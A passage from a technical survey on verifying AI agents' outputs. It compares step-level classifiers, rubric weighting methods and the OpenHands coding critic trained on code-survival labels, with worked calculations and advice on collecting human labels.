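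A simple test for a classifier like VeriLA's is to train a second one on the step-type and position columns alone. If the full classifier is only slightly more accurate, most of its accuracy comes from identifying which kinds of step are difficult. Another test is whether the full classifier can separate good outputs from bad ones within a single step type. Sung and colleagues report accuracy by step type, and it was high except for "identify operands" on GSM8K, where the agents often got the format wrong. But without the failure rate for each type, these figures are as hard to interpret as the overall accuracy.

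### Which columns mattered

To see what each group of columns contributed, Sung and colleagues removed the groups one at a time and retrained the classifier. Removing the criterion scores lowered accuracy most. Removing the repeated-run measures made little difference, although those measures need five extra model calls per step. They show the drops in accuracy in a chart without exact figures, so it's hard to tell how much more the criterion scores mattered.

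This is the paper's best evidence that the users' criteria were worth writing. But the people who labelled the steps could see the same criteria, so the scores and labels partly reflect a shared definition of success.

The result also doesn't show that a classifier was necessary. Sung and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the judge's scores under an all-criteria rule or a plain average. That comparison would take little work, since the scores already exist. If the all-criteria rule also reached 0.88, the extra columns and the training would have added nothing to accuracy.

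### From step scores to a task score

The classifier gives each step a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means success is more likely. Sung and colleagues combine the step scores into one score per task to decide which tasks a person should inspect first.

Suppose the four steps of the ducks plan score 0.9, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. The lowest score is 0.4 and the mean is 0.65. Two other methods weight each step by either its in-degree, the number of steps that feed into it, or its out-degree, the number of steps that use its output. With the edges 1-2, 1-3, 1-4, 2-3 and 3-4, the weights are as follows.

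| Step | Score | In-degree | Out-degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify operands | 0.9 | 0 | 3 |
| 2. Subtract breakfast eggs | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Subtract baking eggs | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 4. Multiply by price | 0.8 | 2 | 0 |

In-degree weighting gives (1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.8) / 5 = 0.60. Out-degree weighting gives (3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.72.

Out-degree weighting ignores step 4, the final step, because no other step uses its output. If step 4's score fell from 0.8 to 0.1, the out-degree score would still be 0.72, even though a wrong multiplication makes the final answer wrong. The mean would fall to 0.48 and the minimum to 0.10. In-degree weighting ignores step 1, whose numbers every later step needs.

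The last two methods divide each score by the step's distance from the start or the end of the plan, so that steps near that point count more. This is undefined for the first or last step, because its distance is 0. Sung and colleagues don't describe a correction, but adding 1 to every distance would avoid this. With that change, the distances from the start are 1, 2, 2 and 2, since step 1 feeds all the other steps directly.

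(0.9/1 + 0.4/2 + 0.5/2 + 0.8/2) / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.75 / 2.5 = 0.70

Measured from the end, the adjusted distances are 2, 3, 2 and 1, and the score is also 0.70.

These weighted scores of 0.60 to 0.72 are useful only for ranking tasks, because none of them is the probability that the whole task succeeded. If every step has to succeed and the step scores are true probabilities, the task's chance of success is at most 40%, the score of its weakest step. If the steps were independent, the chance would be 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 14%. Step 3 depends on step 2, so the real figure is probably between 14% and 40%.

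Even the step scores may not be true probabilities. In the study of coding tasks, the random forest's middle and lower predictions were too high, so tasks given a 40% chance of success succeeded less than 40% of the time. A team that wants to use the scores as probabilities has to compare them with how often steps with those scores succeed.

### Mixed results on whole tasks

Sung and colleagues ranked the tasks by each score and counted how many of the failed tasks a person would find by checking from the lowest score up. Ranking by distance from the end would lead a person to all the failures soonest on Object Counting but slowest on Date Understanding. Distance from the start usually did better than distance from the end, except on GSM8K. The researchers attribute this exception to the number of GSM8K errors in the first step. But errors in the first step should favour distance from the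 start, because it gives that step the most weight.

No method was best on every dataset. The researchers recommend the mean and out-degree weighting as defaults because both gave stable results. They also point out that all the curves rise, but the curves show a running total of failures found, which can't fall. It is fairer to compare each curve with checking tasks in random order, where checking 30% of the tasks finds about 30% of the failures.

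The test sets had 35 tasks for Date Understanding, 40 for Object Counting and 31 for Multi-step Arithmetic. For GSM8K, the researchers list 444 training tasks but give no number of test tasks. They collected labels for 497 tasks, so they may have held out the other 53. They don't report how many tasks failed. If a tenth of the 35 date tasks did, the whole curve would depend on three or four failures.

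The mean is a reasonable default for ranking because it includes every step. For plans where one bad step ruins the answer, the minimum is also useful. Such a plan with nine steps scored 0.95 and one scored 0.05 almost certainly failed, even though its mean is 0.86.

### Predicting each rater's answer

*LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model on a judge's answers to predict how satisfied a particular person will be with a chatbot conversation, on a scale from 1 to 4. This design, first presented in 2024, predates VeriLA.

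The judge, GPT-3.5, answers nine questions about each conversation. One asks about overall satisfaction and the others cover qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and citations. Instead of keeping only the judge's chosen answer, the method records the probability of every possible answer. An answer of 3 with 90% probability and an answer of 3 with 40% probability therefore give different inputs. All these probabilities form the input *x* to a network with two hidden layers:

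z₁ = σ((W₁ + W₁ᵃ)[1, x])

z₂ = σ((W₂ + W₂ᵃ)[1, z₁])

p = softmax((V + Vᵃ)[1, z₂])

The function σ converts each number to a value between 0 and 1, and softmax produces probabilities that add up to 1. The weights W₁, W₂ and V are shared by all raters. The weights marked *a* are adjustments for one human rater, so the network can learn that one person rarely gives a 4 or that another cares a lot about citations.

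In training, the network first learned to predict the raters' answers to all nine questions, and then only their overall satisfaction. The training data consisted of 741 ratings that 24 people gave to conversations with simulated users. For the final test, 13 of these people held 223 real conversations about Microsoft's cloud software and rated them.

| Method | Typical error (RMSE) | Correlation with the rater |
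|---|---|---|
| Judge's most likely answer on satisfaction | 1.186 | 0.106 |
| Judge's average answer on satisfaction | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| Always guess the training average | 0.82 | – |
| Network with the satisfaction question only | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| Network with all nine questions | 0.422 | 0.350 |

RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors raise it disproportionately. Asking the judge directly produced larger errors than guessing the same number every time. Training on that answer alone helped slightly, and adding the answers to the eight detailed questions roughly halved the error.

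On the simulated conversations, the network's error of 0.396 is hard to reconcile with its correlation of 0.401. If both figures covered the same pool of ratings, that correlation would imply an error of at least about 0.82 × √(1 − 0.401²) = 0.75. One possible explanation is that Hashemi and colleagues calculated correlations separately for each rater. The network would then have learned each person's usual score very well but been much weaker at telling that person's good conversations from the bad ones, which is the ability needed to find failures.

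Tests that removed parts of the design support this explanation. Removing the adjustments for individual raters raised the error on real conversations from 0.422 to 0.601, a larger increase than any other change caused. Of the questions, the one about whether citations were present affected the error most. Removing the question about redundancy had almost no effect.

In the most useful experiment, Hashemi and colleagues gave the network the rater's own answers to the eight detailed questions instead of the judge's, and the correlation rose from 0.350 to 0.717. The questions and the network were therefore adequate, and the judge's answers were the weak part. They were especially poor on redundancy, conciseness and efficiency, where they had almost no correlation with people's answers. A newer judge might close some of this gap. A team can run the same experiment one criterion at a time to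 find which of the judge's answers are most worth improving.

VeriLA's classifier predicts a single verdict and doesn't adjust for individual people. That suits arithmetic, where a step that satisfies one person should satisfy everyone. LLM-Rubric's approach is more relevant to the dietitians and teachers who wanted different things from the same answer.

### Learning one weight per criterion

Many teams can keep the weighted sum and learn its weights from labels, which is simpler than training a forest or a neural network. When people have graded by adding up points, ordinary regression can recover how many points each criterion was worth. Rao and Callison-Burch did this for their chemistry exam, where the data listed the criteria each answer met and its total mark but not the value of each criterion. The estimated values were close to whole numbers and explained at least 98.5% of the variation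 in marks on three of the four questions.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models compare pairs of responses on 87 qualities, such as clarity and correctness, and choose an overall winner. Even when two models chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the individual comparisons the researchers analysed. Much of their disagreement about the winner therefore came from how they weighed the qualities, although they agreed less on some important ones, such as factual accuracy.

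The researchers then ignored the judges' overall choices and fitted new weights with logistic regression. Average agreement with the reference labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97% on new pairs, and all 21 judges improved. One of the 17 datasets was unusually easy to predict from style, and without it the average gain was 3.99 points. The table shows how the gain for one judge, Qwen3.5-9B, depended on the number of labels from each dataset.

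| Labels per dataset | Learned weights | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.74% | 66.74% |
| 32 | 67.21% | – |
| 64 | 67.83% | – |
| 128 | 68.24% | – |
| 256 | 70.80% | 66.43% |
| All training data | 71.58% | 73.50% |

Learning the weights worked better than fine-tuning the judge for all four models in this comparison when there were 256 labels, but fine-tuning was better for three of them with all the data. A few hundred labels therefore seem to be enough to learn the weights, but not to fine-tune the judge.

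Part of the benefit of learning how to combine scores can come from putting them on the right scale. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) combined ten judges, each with its own rubric, to predict ratings of 2,000 chatbot answers. A plain average of the judges' scores explained 49.8% of the variation in the ratings. Fitting a straight line to that average, with no separate weights for the judges, apparently raised this to 54.4%. A model with a separate curve for each judge reached 57.5%, and a neural network that could also learn interactions between judges reached only 57.8%. The ratings came from a language model playing 14 characters, including a child and a professor, so the figures may not apply to real people.

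Criteria often overlap, which makes separate weights unstable when labels are scarce. In the consulting study, correlations between the five reasoning criteria ranged from 0.45 to 0.74. *AutoMetrics* (2025) addresses this with partial least squares, which merges the scores into the single combination that best predicts the human labels, then fits the labels to it. *AutoMetrics* also drops any model-written criterion that correlates negatively with the labels.

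### Why equal weights can have unequal effects

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show that a criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by its "gain". The gain is the difference between the judge's average score when the criterion is met and its average score when it isn't.

| | Average score if met | Average score if not met | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
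| Format | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Context sufficiency | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

With equal weights, meeting the format criterion raises the total score 4.5 times as much as having sufficient context, only because the judge's format scores are more extreme.

Correcting the scores by dividing each one by its gain made rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of response groups ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though the researchers calculated the gains from the true labels. Dividing the context scores by their gain of 0.20 also multiplies their random errors by five. A low gain on a criterion is partly a sign that the judge's scores on it should have less influence.

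Weights learned from labels can balance these two effects. They improved the ranking in nine of ten settings, by 0.4 to 5.2 points. The benchmark's official importance weights made it worse in four settings and left it unchanged in two. However, the test put importance weights at a disadvantage, because Fan and colleagues defined the correct ranking by how many criteria each response met, which treats all criteria as equally important.

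VeriLA largely avoids this problem when the judge's scores are all 0 or 1. A tree also depends only on the order of the values in a column, so stretching a column's scale doesn't affect the tree.

### Weights without task labels

Teams with no labels can ask a language model which criteria matter. Asking for all the weights at once doesn't work well. In Yang and colleagues' tests on six benchmarks, it changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 points compared with equal weights. They instead ask the model which criterion in each pair is more important, presenting the pair in both orders, and count a preference only if the two answers match.

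Suppose the model considers accuracy and context equally important and each more important than format. If "more important" means twice the weight, the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. When the comparisons contradict one another, the method asks the model to reconsider them and then calculates the weights that best fit all the comparisons. These weights raised accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points over equal weights, though the researchers chose some settings separately for each benchmark, which may have made the gains larger. The method needs six questions for three criteria, but it would need about 4,400 to 16,300 per task for the banking rubrics, which have 67 to 128 criteria per task.

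In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (October 2026) use a conformal method that weights criteria by uncertainty instead of importance. They ask the judge about each criterion in six different wordings. If the judge answers yes to five of them, the vote is yes with a score of 5/6. The method needs labels for individual criteria (the researchers used about 2,000), but these can come from other tasks.

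For each labelled judgment, they calculate the distance between the vote score and the correct answer, which is 0 when all six answers are right and 1 when all six are wrong. A new vote's weight depends on how many of the labelled judgments had a distance at least as large as its own:

weight = (1 + number of labelled judgments with an equal or larger distance) / (1 + total number of labelled judgments)

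In an invented set of 99 labelled judgments, 70 have a distance of 0, 15 a distance of 1/6, and 14 a distance of 1/3 or more.

| Answers for the winning side | Distance from the vote | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 0 | (1 + 99) / 100 = 1.00 |
| 5 of 6 | 1/6 | (1 + 29) / 100 = 0.30 |
| 4 of 6 | 1/3 | (1 + 14) / 100 = 0.15 |

The method then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 across the criteria.

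The weights come with a mathematical guarantee. For any level, such as 0.15, at most 15% of judgments are both correct and given a weight of 0.15 or less before rescaling. The guarantee holds only if the new judgments resemble the labelled ones closely enough that shuffling them all together would not change the statistics. A new kind of task, or an agent changed by training, can break that assumption.

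The guarantee limits how often the method undervalues correct judgments, but it doesn't ensure low weights for wrong ones. If the judge gives the same wrong answer to all six wordings, that answer gets the full weight. Peng and colleagues found that some judges repeat their mistakes from run to run, and the conformal method can't detect those repeated mistakes.

Accuracy still rose in all 15 combinations of judge and benchmark, by 1.5 to 13.4 points over equal weights without voting. Some of this gain came from the voting. In the combination with the largest gain, voting with equal weights raised accuracy from 62.5% to 68.2%, and the conformal weights raised it further to 75.9%.

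Reducing a criterion's weight whenever the judge is uncertain could be harmful in a step verifier, because the criterion may still be important. Context sufficiency, for example, may be both the hardest criterion to judge and the one that reveals the most failures, in which case the lower weight would hide the steps that most need attention. It would be safer to give the classifier the vote score as another column, or to send the step to a person.

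Most of these weighting studies also compared two or more responses to determine which was better. A step verifier has to decide whether a single output is acceptable, and weights that improve a ranking don't provide a cut-off for that decision.

### When to keep the all-criteria rule

Requiring an output to pass every criterion works better than a classifier when each criterion is necessary and the checks are reliable. If a program finds that a subtraction step returned 12 for 16 − 3, the step should fail however confident the agent was. A random forest might still pass it, because subtraction steps are usually correct and the step's other scores are high. Exact checks should therefore run outside the classifier, so that a step that fails one is rejected whatever the classifier predicts.

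Another reason to keep the all-criteria rule is that labelled failures are often scarce. VeriLA's smallest training set had 211 steps. If 10% of them had failed, the forest would have had to learn the effects of 26 columns from about 21 failures. The all-criteria rule needs no training labels, although a team still needs some labels to test it. It also works immediately for a new step type and doesn't need retraining when the agent changes.

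The rule is also easier to explain, because when it rejects a step, the developer can see which criterion failed. A forest may give a score of 0.4 because of a mixture of the step type, the agent's confidence and one failed criterion, and its 100 trees are hard to read.

A classifier is more useful when there are more criteria and the judge's reliability varies more between them, because requiring every criterion to pass then produces the most false alarms. The team also needs at least a few hundred labels, including plenty of failures. It can then compare four options on the same held-out steps: the all-criteria rule, a plain average of the criterion scores, a classifier that uses only step type and position, and the full classifier. Balanced accuracy is the right measure, along with separate rates for false passes and false alarms. If the full classifier doesn't clearly beat the all-criteria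 rule, there is little reason to maintain it.

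## Training a model to predict criteria and outcomes from agent records

VeriLA's classifier can't score a step until a judge has checked it against the criteria. A team can avoid these judge calls by training one model to predict both the criteria and the outcome from the agent's record. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, called a critic, for OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents. A critic reads an agent's record and estimates how likely the work is to succeed.

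The critic is fast enough to run while a programmer waits. In a test on ten pieces of work, it took an average of 1.1 seconds to check each one, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took 17 seconds to check each against the full list of criteria. The critic can also learn from what later happened to the code, which a judge prompted with criteria alone doesn't do.

### Segments and code survival

A conversation with a coding agent often contains several requests, so Wang, Chen and colleagues divide it into segments. A segment starts with a user message and ends when the agent reports that it has finished. If a user asks for a bug fix and then for a test of the fix, the conversation has two segments. The data contain 151,837 segments from 38,241 conversations.

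The outcome labels come from how programmers usually share code, which is to save changes in batches called commits and propose them to a project in a pull request that maintainers can merge or reject. The merge label records whether the maintainers merged the pull request. Every segment linked to the pull request gets the same label, even if later work replaced that segment's code.

Code survival gives each segment its own label. It is the share of the lines a segment added or changed that remain in the final merged version:

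survival = lines still present at the merge / all lines the segment added or changed

Suppose a segment produced two commits. The first has 40 lines, of which 30 remain at the merge, and the second has 10 lines, none of which remain. Survival is (30 + 0) / (40 + 10) = 60%.

A program finds which segment made a commit by searching the agent's record for the identifier that appears when a commit is created. If the link is uncertain, the segment gets no survival label. Most segments have no outcome label of either kind.

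| | Segments | With a survival label | With a merge label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 150,290 | 4,266 | 8,203 |
| Test | 1,547 | 1,083 | 1,547 |
| Total | 151,837 | 5,349 (4%) | 9,750 (6%) |

Work that never led to a commit has no survival label, so the labelled segments aren't a random sample and leave out many ordinary requests. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who agreed to share them. The most common specific request, at 18.2% of prompts, was for help understanding existing code, and a survival label doesn't measure whether the agent explained that code correctly.

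### The 24 features

The critic's criteria are 24 features of a segment, most of them signs that something went wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues gave o3 and Claude Opus 4 a sample of real conversations and benchmark attempts, and asked them to propose behaviours that distinguished successes from failures. Experts then merged, split and reworded the suggestions until the list stopped changing. VeriLA's criteria instead came from users who wrote down what they had learned from doing the task.

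| Group | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's behaviour | 13 | Misunderstood the request; skipped reasonable tests; repeated a failed action at least three times; added something nobody asked for |
| The user's next message | 9 | Corrects the agent; complains; asks to undo the work; overall sentiment |
| Infrastructure | 2 | An outside service failed; the agent's earlier actions caused a fault |

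These features also differ from VeriLA's criteria, which are about whether the output is right. Most of the features describe how the agent worked, and an agent can skip the tests and still write correct code.

o3 labelled the features for every segment, using the agent's record and the user's next message if there was one. It didn't see whether the code survived or the maintainers merged it, so it couldn't adjust its labels to fit the outcome. The prompt told it to mark a problem only when it could point to specific evidence. Even so, it marked 40% of the test segments as ignoring an instruction. Wang, Chen and colleagues report no human check of these labels, so some of the 40% may be o3's mistakes.

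The nine features about the user's next message are harder for the critic than for o3, because the critic's input ends when the agent finishes. The critic has to predict whether the user will complain or ask to undo the work.

### Learning from segments without an outcome

The critic started as Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. According to the model card that OpenHands published, training adjusted all of its weights using binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong probabilities. For a yes-or-no label *y* (1 or 0) and a predicted probability *p*, the penalty is:

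loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the label is 1, a prediction of 0.8 costs 0.22 and a prediction of 0.2 costs 1.61. Wang, Chen and colleagues don't give a formula for the whole objective, but their description amounts to this:

segment loss = sum of the feature losses + m × success loss

Here *m* is 1 if the segment has an outcome label and 0 if it doesn't. The paper doesn't give the weight of the features relative to success.

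Suppose o3 marked a segment as lacking tests and the critic gave that feature a probability of 0.7, which adds 0.36 to the loss. If the code's outcome is unknown, the critic's success prediction adds nothing to the loss. The segment still helps train the critic to predict success, because the critic uses the same internal weights to predict features and success. It learns to recognise behaviours such as skipping tests from segments without known outcomes, then uses the segments with known outcomes to learn how those behaviours relate to success.

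The training data also included 4,238 attempts at tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of programming problems with automatic tests. Together with the 4,266 real segments that had survival labels, this meant about half of the survival critic's success labels came from tests.

The critic could read at most 64,000 tokens, so the researchers removed the beginning of longer segments. At least a tenth of the real segments were over this limit, and the missing part may have included the user's request.

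### Whether the features accompany failure

Before training on the features, it makes sense to check that they are related to success. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared the success rates of segments with and without a feature. If 50% of the segments with incomplete work succeed and 71% of the others do, the difference is −21 percentage points. On the SWE-Gym and SWE-bench benchmarks, success means passing the tests.

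| Feature | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | −21 | −21 | +1 |
| Insufficient testing | −21 | −14 | −1 |
| Insufficient debugging | −18 | −15 | +2 |
| Insufficient analysis of existing code | −15 | −15 | −4 |
| Misunderstood the request | −25 | −16 | −5 |
| Repeated a failed action | −20 | −19 | +6 |
| Added something unrequested | −2 | −5 | +4 |
| User asks to undo the work | – | – | −13 |

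The core failures lowered success by roughly 15 to 21 points on the benchmarks. In real use, most differences were close to zero, and some failures were associated with higher success. Real-use differences of four points or more are statistically significant, including the higher success rates for agents that repeated failed actions or added something unrequested. File management errors and risky actions were also associated with higher success, by 6 and 5 points respectively.

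Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to noisy outcome labels and to conversations in which several segments affect the same code. For example, an agent may leave a function half-written and complete it after the user's next message. The first segment's implementation is then incomplete, but its lines survive. Repeated failures may also be more common in long tasks that the user is determined to finish. Nobody has tested these explanations, and errors in o3's labels could also have weakened the relationship.

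A request to undo the work was the clearest warning sign in real use, but it partly describes the outcome, since undoing the work removes the code. The table gives little support for a rule that rejects a segment whenever the agent shows one of the 13 faults.

### Predicting real outcomes

The main measure of the critic is AUC, the fraction of success-failure pairs in which the success has the higher score. Guessing scores 0.5. Suppose three successful segments score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failed ones score 0.6 and 0.3. The success has the higher score in five of the six pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

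| Trained on | AUC for merging | AUC for survival |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attempts only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Real outcomes, without the features | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Real outcomes, with the features | 0.58 | 0.69 |

Critics trained only on benchmark attempts did no better than guessing when judging real work. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this to benchmark tasks having a fixed goal and a test, while real users' goals change and signals of success are sparse or late.

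Maintainers may also reject code that passes its tests. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the evaluation organisation METR, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to fix the problem.

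For real outcomes, adding the features raised the AUC for predicting survival from 0.65 to 0.69 but lowered it for predicting merging from 0.64 to 0.58. With about 1,000 test segments, each survival figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.03, or more if segments from the same conversation are similar. The 0.04 gain could therefore be partly due to chance.

Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that survival is the better training signal by comparing its score of 0.69 with the other label's 0.58, but the two scores measure success at predicting different things. Without the features, the scores are almost equal (0.65 and 0.64). A fairer test would train one critic on each label and have both predict the same outcome.

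The survival result also depended on how the researchers turned a percentage into a label. They tried three options, which the example segment with 60% survival illustrates.

| Definition of success | Label for 60% survival | AUC for survival |
|---|---|---|
| Every line survives | 0 | 0.69 |
| At least half the lines survive | 1 | 0.54 |
| No cut-off: predict the share itself | 0.6 | 0.51 |

With the features, only the strictest definition produced a useful critic. The other two produced critics that performed close to chance, so a team training its own critic should try several definitions and choose one using data kept separate from the final test.

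An AUC of 0.69 still leaves many errors. The best survival critic accepted 87% of the successes, and 60% of the segments it accepted were successes. About 54% of the survival test segments were successes, judging by the precision of the critics that accepted nearly everything. Out of 1,000 such segments, the critic would accept 470 of the 540 successes and about 313 of the 460 failures, a false pass rate of 68%. Its F1, with success as the positive class, was 0.71, compared with 0.70 for accepting every segment.

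Recognising how an agent behaved seems easier than predicting whether people will keep its code. The critic was better at reproducing o3's feature labels, averaging an AUC of 0.78 over the 15 features about the agent and its infrastructure. Its AUC was 0.94 for repeated failed actions but only 0.70 for ignored instructions.

### Choosing among several attempts

A weakly predictive score can still help choose between attempts at the same task. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted every problem four times, and from the eight attempts the critic picked the one it scored highest. The choice affects the result only when some attempts pass the tests and others fail, which happened on 148 problems.

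| How the attempt was chosen | Share of the 148 problems solved |
|---|---|
| At random | 57.9% |
| Critic trained on benchmark attempts only | 45.6% |
| Survival critic without the features | 63.6% |
| Survival critic with the features | 73.8% |

On the problems where the choice made a difference, the critic with the features beat random choice by 15.9 points. Over the whole benchmark, the gain was 4.6 points, from 73.2% to 77.8%, because the choice didn't matter on the other 352 problems. The 15.9-point gain measures how well the critic chooses, but a team with tasks like these would gain only 4.6 points overall.

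Some of the 15.9 points may come from recognising which model wrote the attempt. The critic beat random choice by 14.8 points when it chose among four attempts from the mixed pool, but by only 3.9 points when all four were by Sonnet and 2.6 when all four were by Opus. If Opus usually wrote better code, a critic could gain a lot by preferring its style. The benchmark-only critic may have done so much worse than chance partly because it preferred the weaker model. Wang, Chen and colleagues don't compare their critic with a rule that always picks an Opus attempt, which would be the obvious check.

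The features made the critic more consistent across the two models. Without them, it beat random choice by 7.0 points on Sonnet's attempts but did 8.1 points worse than random on Opus's.

A second use is early stopping, in which the agent makes one attempt at a time and stops at the first that the critic scores above 0.5. With the critic that had the features, the agent stopped after an average of 1.35 attempts, 83% fewer than the eight needed for ranking. The share of the 148 problems solved was reportedly 17.7 percentage points higher than when an attempt was chosen at random. Without the features, the gain was slightly larger, at 19.1 points, but the agent took an average of 1.76 attempts.

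These gains are surprisingly large. An average of 1.35 attempts means the critic rejected about 0.35 attempts per problem. If every rejected attempt had failed and 57.9% of the replacements had passed, the gain over accepting the first attempt would be about 20 points. A gain of 17.7 points would therefore require almost every rejected attempt to have failed, but the critic's AUC on SWE-bench was only 0.62. Even the benchmark-only critic gained 12.9 points from early stopping, although it did worse than chance when choosing among all eight attempts. A team could repeat the comparison on its own tasks, with "accept the first attempt" as the baseline.

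OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. Some tests reject correct solutions. The 148 problems with mixed results may include many with such tests, so the critic may sometimes have been marked wrong for choosing working code. OpenAI also found that Claude Opus 4.5 could recall details of at least one published solution.

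Wang, Chen and colleagues also used the critic to choose training examples for a coding model. The model solved 46.6% of SWE-bench Verified before training and 47.8% after training on the critic's choices, a difference of six problems. Training instead on the same number of segments whose code had fully survived raised the score to 50.4%. Where real outcome labels exist, they seem more useful than the critic's predictions.

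### What merging and survival fail to measure

Both labels record what people did with the code, which depends only partly on whether the code was correct. Three invented cases show where the labels do not match the code's correctness.

| What happened | Merge label | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainer merges a fix with an unnoticed bug | Success | 100% |
| The user rewrites every line of a correct fix to match the project's style | Success | 0% |
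| The agent correctly deletes 200 unused lines | Success | None, because there are no added or changed lines to count |

Maintainers often merge agents' attempts to make software faster that don't deliver the claimed improvement. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li et al., 2026) re-ran 30 merged fixes and found that 18 delivered the improvement, three fell short of the claim, and nine gave no significant gain or made the software slower. Of the 23 rejected fixes that the researchers managed to run, six delivered what they claimed. Merging therefore seems to be some evidence of quality, although the researchers selected the two groups differently and call the test of rejected fixes a pilot.

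Whether maintainers merge a change also depends on who submitted it. Qi and colleagues found that acceptance rose with the agent's track record in the project, from 31–37% to 70%. Maintainers gave no reason for 61% of rejections. They may also disagree with one another. In the METR study, the reviewers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. A critic that judged correctness perfectly would still fail to predict many merge decisions.

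Whether an agent's code survives into a user's commits depends on how carefully the user checks it. Baumann and colleagues found that 65.0% of agents' code survived in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the committed code, compared with 55.9% where people and agents shared the writing. But commits from the first group introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves. The higher survival rate may come from better code or from less scrutiny. A critic trained on survival could learn to favour code that users tend not to inspect.

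The survival label also leaves out what happens after the merge, when many bugs are found. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed merged code for at least five months. With each pull request weighted equally, later commits modified 24% of the lines written by agents such as GitHub Copilot, 38% of those written by the more autonomous agent Devin, and 34.5% of those written by humans. About 36% of the commits that modified agents' code were bug fixes.

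Following the code for longer would catch some of these bugs, but it wouldn't give a clean label, because programmers also modify good code to add features. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) later analysed largely the same data in many ways. When every line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that people modified Devin's code sooner than human code. Only three did when the analysis allowed for similarities between lines from the same project.

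Survival is therefore a reasonable way to learn what users keep, but Wang, Chen and colleagues warn against treating it as proof of correctness. A team could have people check a sample of surviving and discarded code to measure how often each label is wrong.

### Using the critic's score

OpenHands uses the critic as an early filter, the first of two layers described in *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026). The second layer has an automated code reviewer and an agent that runs the software to test the changes. The critic lets through about two-thirds of failures, so it makes sense to put it first, where later checks can catch some of what it misses.

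The OpenHands user guide *Critic (Experimental)* describes an optional setting that sends the agent back to improve its work. By default, the agent must try again, up to three times, if its predicted chance of success is below 60% or the probability of any one problem is above 75%. An agent that probably skipped its tests would have to try again even with a high success score. In real use, skipping tests lowered success by only one point, so a team should check whether these retries improve the result enough to justify running them.

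Problem categories may be more useful for advising an agent than for predicting outcomes. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic on critiques by a stronger model. The critic reads the agent's record every 5 or 10 steps, looks for 12 kinds of error and writes a short suggestion for the agent. It raised the success rates of six coding agents on SWE-bench Verified by 5.6 to 16.0 points. It doesn't predict whether the final work will succeed, so it would complement a verifier but not replace one.

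Few teams have 150,000 segments to train on, but they can use the critic that OpenHands has released. Wang, Chen and colleagues caution that a critic trained in one setting may not work for other users or products. Before relying on its scores, a team should compare them with a few hundred outcomes of its own, including some from work that users abandoned before any commit.

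## Collecting human labels and measuring agreement

Merge decisions and surviving lines of code are only indirect evidence of whether an agent's work was right. To measure how often a verifier is wrong, a team needs people to label a sample of the agent's steps.

### The order of work

1. Draw a random sample of tasks and take every step of each task.
2. Write a guide that defines the labels and settles the awkward cases.
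3. Run a pilot on a few tasks, compare the labels and revise the guide.
4. Have two people label every step independently, without seeing each other's labels or the verifier's verdicts.
5. Have a third person settle the disagreements by rechecking the evidence.
6. Set aside whole tasks for the final test, and keep them from anyone who trains or adjusts the verifier.

The first step is easy to get wrong because failures are scarce, so a team may look for them among the steps the verifier flagged. Suppose the verifier from the 100-step table has judged 1,000 new steps, passing 850 and flagging 150, and the team labels 100 from each group. At the table's error rates, the team finds 80 failures among the flagged steps it labels and about 9.4 among the passed ones. Calculating recall from these raw counts gives 80 / 89.4 = 89%, but the true recall is 60%. Each labelled flagged step represents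 1.5 steps and each labelled passed step represents 8.5, so the correct calculation is (80 × 1.5) / (80 × 1.5 + 9.4 × 8.5) = 60%.

In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed most of this procedure on a large scale. Their benchmark has 305 desktop tasks divided into 2,814 subgoals, such as adding a slide to a presentation. For every step an agent took, people recorded which subgoal the step targeted, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress on it, and whether the step completed it.

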